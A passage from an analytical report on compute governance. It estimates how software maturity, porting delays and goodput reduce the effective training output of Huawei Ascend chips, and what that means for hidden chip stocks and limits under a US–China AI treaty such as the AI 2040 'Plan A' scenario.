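| 910B | 24 | 376 TFLOP/s | *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* |
| 910C, one die | Not stated | About 353 TFLOP/s | Sun and colleagues |
| 910C, one die | 25 | 379 TFLOP/s | Xue and colleagues |
| 910C, both dies | Not stated | 781 TFLOP/s | Tan |

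The figure of 353 TFLOP/s is what 24 cores would reach if each were as fast as a core of the 20-core 910B, so the disagreement over the 910C probably comes from different assumptions about core count and clock speed. Multiplying Tan's peak by Sun and colleagues' MFU would overstate the output by 11%.

Confusing dies with packages causes a larger error. Sun and colleagues call 353 TFLOP/s the "per-chip" peak, but their 384 cards ran as 768 separate devices, so that figure is the peak of one die. Mistaking the 768 devices for whole packages and using Tan's peak would give an MFU of 8.6% instead of 19.1%.

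Counting in H100-equivalents does not remove these difficulties. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's method, which divides a chip's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Like the draft agreement's count, this leaves out software losses. The result also depends on which version of the H100 is used. *AscendFHE* lists 756 TFLOP/s for the PCIe version, while the draft agreement uses 989. A 910C package is worth 0.79 H100s by the draft's figure and 1.03 by the PCIe figure.

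### The same model on H100 and Ascend

Ideally, an analyst would measure how much of the loss comes from the domestic stack by comparing the same model on both platforms. He et al. came close to this when they tested their agent-built engines for a dense 1-billion-parameter model on two H100s and on two Ascend 910s.

| Software | MFU on H100 | MFU on Ascend | Ascend ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard framework (Megatron-LM or MindSpeed) | 48.5% | 40.2% | 0.83 |
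| Agent-built engine | 50.8% | 46.4% | 0.91 |

With standard software, the Ascend chips achieved a 17% smaller share of their rated speed than the H100s did. New engines reduced this gap to 9%, which suggests that about half of it came from software that could be improved. Agents helped the Ascend port more because MindSpeed left more room for improvement than Megatron-LM.

These ratios are uncertain because He and colleagues do not state the peak they used for Ascend. One of their kernels is written for 20 matrix cores, which suggests they used the version with a peak of 295 TFLOP/s. If they divided by 376 instead, the Ascend MFUs would be 22% too low and there would be no real gap. The H100s also processed four texts at a time, compared with two on Ascend, and larger batches usually make matrix multiplication more efficient.

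A test on two devices also leaves out most of what makes large runs slow. Each device processed 40 texts before exchanging gradients with the other. By the ring formula, a device in a group of 32 has to send almost twice as much data, probably over slower links between servers. The test also needed only data parallelism, and with two devices there was little chance that either would start late or fail.

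In longer runs by He and colleagues, MindSpeed's MFU for the 1-billion-parameter model was 33.6% on 32 Ascend devices, 16% lower than on two. They did not run that model on a larger group of H100s, but Megatron-LM's MFU for a 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 43.9% on two H100s to 40.3% on 16, a loss of 8%. If the larger model had lost the same share on H100s, the ratio of Ascend to H100 MFU would be about 0.75 instead of 0.83. This estimate is rough because the H100 runs used fewer devices and slightly different versions of the smaller model.

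The losses could be larger still for an MoE model on thousands of chips. Tan reports a similar problem with inference, where Huawei achieved only about half its benchmark throughput in a trial on a production system. He links this to uneven load on the experts, which also slows training. The ratio of 0.83 is therefore better understood as the result of a favourable test than as an average for large runs.

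### Limits that better software cannot remove

Part of the difference between the platforms comes from the chips themselves. *AscendFHE* compares how fast they multiply matrices and add 32-bit integers. On an H100, matrix multiplication is about 30 times as fast as addition, and on the 910B3 it is 64 times as fast. Integer addition is only a small part of training, but the comparison shows that work outside the cube cores slows the Ascend chip relatively more. Kernel fusion cannot make the vector cores themselves faster.

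Memory bandwidth is a less likely explanation for a low MFU. Tan lists a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second for a 910C package and 7.9 for each chip in NVIDIA's NVL72 system. But the NVIDIA chip is about 3.2 times as fast at arithmetic, so the 910C has around 30% more bandwidth for each operation it can perform. The 910C's low bandwidth limits how much one chip can deliver, but the peak rate in the formula already reflects most of that disadvantage.

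The amount of memory matters more. Sun and colleagues had to recompute intermediate results in 47 of the 51 layers of their MoE model because the 64 gigabytes on each die could not hold them. Reflection did not have to recompute anything when it pretrained Beam. MFU does not count recomputation, so if the 47 layers repeated their whole forward pass, the Ascend chips were working at about 25% of their peak when their MFU was 19.1%. Software can relieve the memory shortage by moving data to the host processors, as the Shenzhen team did.

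Electric power limits the number of chips that can run at once. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 100,000 packages in the example, equal to about 79,000 H100s, would need around 166 megawatts, plus power for cooling. If the owner had only half that power, about half the chips would stand idle. The formula should count this loss as fewer chips and leave the MFU unchanged, because better software would not bring the idle chips into use.

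### Adding the cost of delay

Chips produce no usable output while their owner is still porting the software. If a state has two years to train and spends the first six months on the port, it loses a quarter of the possible output. It would lose half if it had only one year, and none if engineers finished the port before the training period began.

The loss could be smaller if the chips do some useful work during the port, such as small training runs or inference. It could also be smaller if the stock grows over time, as it may. If 100,000 chips arrive at a steady rate over two years, only a sixteenth of the total chip-months fall in the first six months, because few chips have arrived by then. A six-month port would therefore remove about 6% of the possible output instead of 25%.

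Porting is also getting faster. The Shenzhen team, which started from a working recipe, passed 30% MFU within six weeks, and teams with suitable chips can now start from DeepSeek's Ascend kernels. Six months is therefore a cautious assumption for a team that can use published software, but it could be too short for one that has to build its own stack for a new chip.

To estimate the total penalty, an analyst can compare the domestic stack with mature software on chips of the same rated speed. Suppose the MFU is 0.83 times as high, as in the test with standard frameworks, and the goodput 0.95 times as high, for example 86% instead of 90%. With a six-month port in a two-year window, the state gets:

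0.83 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.59

The stock would deliver 59% of what it could with mature software available from the first day, so its 79,000 H100-equivalents would be equivalent to about 47,000. This factor replaces the comparison with NVIDIA's software. It should not be applied to the 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP calculated earlier, because an MFU measured on Ascend already includes the losses of the Ascend stack.

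In this example, the delay costs the most. Without it, the stock would deliver 79% of its potential. Closing the gap in MFU would raise the output only to 71%, and closing the gap in goodput to 62%. Other assumptions change the order:

| Assumptions | Relative MFU | Relative goodput | Share of time left | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-built engine, six-week port | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
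| Standard framework, six-month port | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| The same, with frequent interruptions | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| The same, with a one-year port | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Untuned recipe for a large MoE model, six-month port | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The relative goodput of 0.79 is Beam's goodput before Reflection installed a set of fixes (73.2%) divided by its goodput for the rest of the run (92.3%). Even a well-funded team with NVIDIA chips can lose a fifth of its output without such fixes. The last row uses the Shenzhen team's original MFU and treats the 34.22% it reached later as the level of mature software. This probably overstates the port's relative performance, because mature software might reach a higher MFU.

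For a large MoE model, poor tuning can thus reduce output far more than a six-month delay. A state with a long window therefore has time to tune the software before training. Training at 34.22% for eight months produces about as much as training at 11.67% for two years, so a team with two years could spend nearly 16 months on tuning alone and lose no output. In practice, it could start training with the slow version right away and restart from a checkpoint whenever a faster one was ready.

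## What secrecy changes

The evidence so far comes from teams that worked openly. They published code, asked Huawei for help and learned from one another's failures. A secret team could read what they published, but it might draw attention to itself by reporting a fault or asking a question. How much output it would lose as a result depends mainly on whether anyone else uses the same chips.

### Widely used chips and secret designs

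Suppose two hidden stocks of chips have the same rated power, but one consists of Ascend 910Cs, which many companies use openly, and the other of a new design that only the hidden project has. Most losses from the earlier steps of the port would shrink for the 910Cs and return for the secret design.

| Source of loss | Hidden 910Cs | Hidden chips of a secret design |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the port | Weeks, if a similar model already runs on the chip | Many months, because the compiler, library and drivers are new too |
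| Slow kernels | Small for common operations, since tuned kernels are public | Large, since every kernel starts untuned |
| Communication | Moderate, since settings from other clusters need adjusting | Large, since nobody has run the library at scale |
| Wrong results | Users have already found many faults, and several working frameworks exist for comparison | The team has to find every fault itself, with no trusted program on the same chip |
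| Interruptions | Depend on the project's own cluster, but recovery software exists | Unknown failure rate and untested recovery |

The Shenzhen team's results allow a rough comparison. Suppose the team with the 910Cs can copy the tuned software and reach an MFU of 34.22%, while the team with the secret design stays at the 11.67% of the untuned recipe. Suppose also that they have two years, that their ports take six weeks and one year, and that their relative goodput is 0.95 and 0.79, the two values used in the last section. The ratio of their outputs is then:

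(34.22 ÷ 11.67) × (0.95 ÷ 0.79) × (0.94 ÷ 0.50) = 6.6

Nobody has documented a secret port, so these inputs are guesses. The 11.67% may even be too high for the secret design, because the untuned recipe already ran on CANN, which Huawei had been improving for years.

But a hidden stock is more likely to consist of widely used chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no state can currently build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. A secretly designed chip would therefore have to be made in a known factory, where inspectors would be looking for it. Chips that a state set aside before the agreement would probably come from ordinary production.

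Many real cases would fall in between. A secret successor to the 910C could inherit much of its software, just as the Ascend 950 kept the 910B's instructions for the cube cores. Conversely, public software may not quite fit a widely used chip. Shan and Patel found many variants of the Ascend 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory and cache, because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. The one they tested had 28 cube cores. If a kernel cuts its work into 28 equal tiles, a variant with 24 cores needs two rounds, and only four cores are used in the second. The kernel takes twice as long until somebody changes the tiling.

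### What a hidden project would lack

Vendor engineers can fix problems that a customer cannot diagnose, such as the power-saving firmware that slowed China Telecom's TeleChat3 runs. A state that controls the chip maker can order its engineers to help a hidden project, but each person brought in is another possible witness. Koopmanschap and Barten list whistleblower protections, interviews and monitoring of researchers' employment among the proposed ways to find hidden sites. The project would have to weigh better software against letting more people know that the project exists.

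Outside users find rare faults much faster than one project can. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million chip-days. If all 800,000 Ascend chips that Huawei made in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, were in use, somebody would encounter the fault almost every day. A project with 10,000 chips would encounter it about once every 100 days. A hidden team using widely used chips could download the fix, while a team with a secret design would have to wait for the fault, recognise it and find the cause. The advantage of widely used chips is smaller for faults that appear only in large training runs, because most users never attempt one.

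Large test clusters matter because some slowdowns, such as delays from late servers, hardly show on small ones. Users of the 910C can read about such problems before they build a cluster. The team with a secret design would discover them on the chips it wanted to train with, and would lose training time while looking for the cause.

A port can fail even with all this help, as DeepSeek found with R2, and a hidden team working without that help could well fail too. But DeepSeek tried before Meituan had trained LongCat-2.0 on domestic chips, and each such success makes the next one easier for anyone using the same hardware.

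### What it could still use

Nobody can recall code once others have copied it, so an agreement signed in 2027 would leave every earlier release for Ascend in circulation, including DeepSeek's kernels. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's inference framework, DeepInfer, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it.

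More such code will probably follow. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) describes how Chinese model companies, which used to only buy chips, have begun to build software for domestic ones. Shan and Patel explain that DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs and Huawei needs a leading laboratory to show what its chips can do, so each gains from helping the other. Both companies would still have that motive under an agreement that continued to allow inference.

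Coding agents reduce the number of people a port requires, which helps a hidden project more than an open one. ForgeTrain's agents needed only a working training script and a configuration file from a person. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute has also released AscendGYM, a public benchmark for improving Ascend kernels, according to Clark in *Import AI 482*. The benchmark makes such kernels easier to write with AI, because developers can measure which agents and methods work. Agents would help less with a secret chip design, because they would have no published kernels to learn from and the project would have to write its own tests.

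Engineers also gain experience from lawful work. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that China wants domestic chips to supply 80% of a national network of AI data centers by 2028, though local factories may not be able to make enough. People building and running these centers would learn a great deal about the same chips a hidden project might use.

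What they learn would depend on the agreement. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP limit drafted by Scher and colleagues, the 1,000-package cluster from the first section could train for 52 days, but a cluster ten times as large would reach the limit in about five days. Laboratories could not lawfully run a large cluster for months, so their experience with such runs would come from before the agreement and slowly become outdated.

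### Plan A's estimate of hidden compute

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, considers how many chips a state could hide. The group, known for its earlier scenario AI 2027, recommends "Plan A" but does not predict it. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Companies may keep training AI there under a shared limit on its capabilities.

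Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the group expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The scenario's Covert Project Supplement estimates that if China began a year before the deal and worked competently, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group is 80% confident that the true figure lies in this range.

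One reader of the supplement cites a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not adjusted for the chance that inspectors find them. That would be 0.75% of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that exist in the scenario at the start of 2029. Alexander's 1.5% would be 3 million, just above the top of the range. In one branch of the story, the hidden project has only about 500,000.

Tracing 98.5% of the chips would be a large improvement on what outsiders can do today. Epoch AI traced 78% of frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owner. Governments can demand sales records that independent researchers never see, so they should do better, but nobody has tested by how much.

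The estimate probably includes no discount for software. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, the group's previous scenario, defined H100-equivalents by converting the processing performance of all AI chips into units of the H100. If Plan A uses the same definition, its figure of 1.5 million measures the chips' rated performance.

The right discount depends on where the chips came from. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power. Smuggled NVIDIA chips run CUDA, so their owners don't have to port anything. If *d* is the domestic share of a hidden stock and *r* is the output of those chips relative to mature software, then:

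effective compute = rated compute × (1 − d + d × r)

The values of *r* below come from the last section, except the one for the secret design, which is 0.34 × 0.79 × 0.50, or 0.13.

| Situation of the domestic chips | Relative output | Effective H100-equivalents if all chips are domestic | If half are domestic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1.00 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Agent-built engine, six-week port | 0.81 | 1.2 million | 1.4 million |
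| Standard framework, six-month port | 0.59 | 890,000 | 1.2 million |
| Untuned recipe for a large MoE model, six-month port | 0.24 | 360,000 | 930,000 |
| Secret design, one-year port | 0.13 | 200,000 | 850,000 |

For widely used chips, a discount of 20% to 40% seems reasonable. That is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of chips, since the top of the supplement's range is 14 times the bottom. An analyst with limited time would learn more by narrowing the range of chip counts than by refining the MFU.

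The discounts would also shrink over the period that matters in Plan A. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a hidden project would need more than a decade to build AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage. The relative output of 0.59 assumed a two-year window, and a six-month port takes up a quarter of that. Over ten years, the same port takes up only 5% of the time, so the relative output rises to 0.75 even if the software never gets faster.

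The group is optimistic that hidden projects would fall behind even with good software, because they would have far fewer chips. In the branch with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, about 100 million do AI research in the open, a ratio of 200 to one. Multiplying the hidden compute by a software discount of 0.59 would raise the ratio to about 340 to one. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about the plan, explain that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Smuggled chips would mostly have mature software, so that argument depends only on the number of chips.

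Plan A could reduce the software penalty. Its companies would keep training large models on declared chips and would have to publish their research, so a hidden project with the same chips would benefit from their progress. Plan A acknowledges that algorithms spread easily and calls for regulators to steer companies towards advances that are harder to copy, including software designed together with particular hardware. Such software would become less useful to a hidden project with older chips as the companies moved to new ones.

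### When most of the work is inference

The discounts above apply to ordinary training, but a hidden project might spend much of its time on reinforcement learning. Part of that work is generating the answers the model learns from. This step is inference, and domestic chips have a better record at inference than at training.

Inference can take up most of the chip time in this work, even though it is a small part of the computation. Generating a token requires about two FLOPs per active parameter and training on it requires six, so if the model trains on each token once, inference accounts for a quarter of the FLOPs. But chips usually generate text at a small fraction of their peak speed, because they have to read many weights from memory to produce each token. If they reach 5% of peak in generation and 30% in training, inference takes twice as long as training (2 ÷ 0.05 = 40, compared with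 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20), or two thirds of the chip time.

With *w* as the share of time that inference would take on mature software, the relative output for the whole mixture is:

relative output = 1 ÷ (w ÷ r for inference + (1 − w) ÷ r for training)

Suppose domestic chips achieve 50% of their mature output in training and 90% in inference. The stock would then deliver 50% of its potential in pretraining and 71% in the reinforcement learning example. These inputs are illustrative, and the share of inference varies with the length of the answers and the number that the team discards.

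DeepSeek's live service shows that inference on Ascend works at scale. The company published figures for two hours of traffic to its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second, according to TechNode.

The figures are less helpful for estimating efficiency. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that each card processed 929,600 input tokens per second, but 97.2% of these were already in a cache of earlier work, so each card computed only the remaining 26,030. Reinforcement learning can reuse the question when a model writes several answers to it, but each answer is new text. The article's headline also presents 138 tokens per second as a whole card's output, when it is the speed of a single answer. A card can write many answers at once,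 and without knowing how many, an outsider cannot calculate its total output or compare it with an NVIDIA chip's, so the 0.9 is still a guess.

Reinforcement learning also places stricter demands on inference than a chat service does. An operator that gave inconsistent results severely damaged Zhipu's model in training, but chatbot users would hardly have noticed the differences. DeepSeek's figures are for the Ascend 950, and on older chips Yu got correct answers only after repairing the inference plugin.

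The mix of work still affects an estimate. A hidden team could start from the published weights of an open model, as the Shenzhen team did, and skip pretraining, the task for which domestic chips have the weakest record. It would also reach a FLOP limit more slowly. The chips in the example average 13% of their peak over the whole process, so they would take more than twice as long to reach 10²⁴ FLOP as in pretraining at 30%. An agreement that limits only FLOPs would therefore allow more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

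### Consequences for treaty limits

Negotiators could treat the software penalty as a margin of safety. About 120 H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year with mature software, at an MFU of 30% and a goodput of 90%. If poor software cut their output to a quarter, a state would need about 475. Negotiators might then decide that inspectors need to find only stocks above 475, which would make inspections cheaper and less intrusive.

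At present this margin would make little difference, because inspectors cannot reliably find stocks nearly that small. Satellites start to miss sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size running at a quarter of normal output would still pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 days. The smallest stock in the table of discounts, 200,000 effective H100-equivalents, would pass it in about five hours.

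A delay can be more useful than a low MFU because it gives inspectors time to find the site before it has produced anything. If they had a 50% chance of finding a hidden site in any given year, a six-month port would give them a 29% chance of finding it before training began. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could locate large data centers in days or weeks. However, the delay helps only if the port starts after the agreement begins. For a widely used chip, engineers could openly finish the port beforehand, or other companies could do it for them. Only a secret chip design would be likely to cause a long delay after the agreement begins.

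The penalty could disappear without any visible change in the chip stock, which is a reason not to rely on it. Inspectors can watch a factory or count chips in a shipment, but someone can copy better software to a hidden site. If the agreement had allowed for 475 H100-equivalents and the software then caught up, the same chips could perform 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, four times the limit. Tuning took the Shenzhen team only weeks, and renegotiating a treaty limit would probably take much longer.

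Better training methods would shrink the margin too. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a relative output of 0.59 would set a hidden project back by only nine months, and one of 0.24 by about two years. Agreements should last longer than that, but they may not. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of a 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that happened, a hidden project might by then have well-tuned software.

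If negotiators ignore a performance penalty that exists, inspectors do some unnecessary work, but if they count on one that has disappeared, a state can break the limit with a stock of accelerators that the agreement treated as harmless. Treaty limits should therefore use rated power, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Estimates of usable output are better suited to decisions that officials can revise every few months, such as which suspected site to inspect first.

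For widely used chips, inspectors could measure the MFU by running the best public software on declared chips of the same type once or twice a year. The result would be a lower bound on what a hidden team could achieve, since that team might have private improvements, but it would show how quickly the penalty was shrinking. Evidence about a site's equipment could narrow the estimate further. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records to find hidden data centers, and the same records might show what kind of network a site has. For a secret design, inspectors would have no declared chips to test, so the safest assumption would be that its software is as good as anyone else's.
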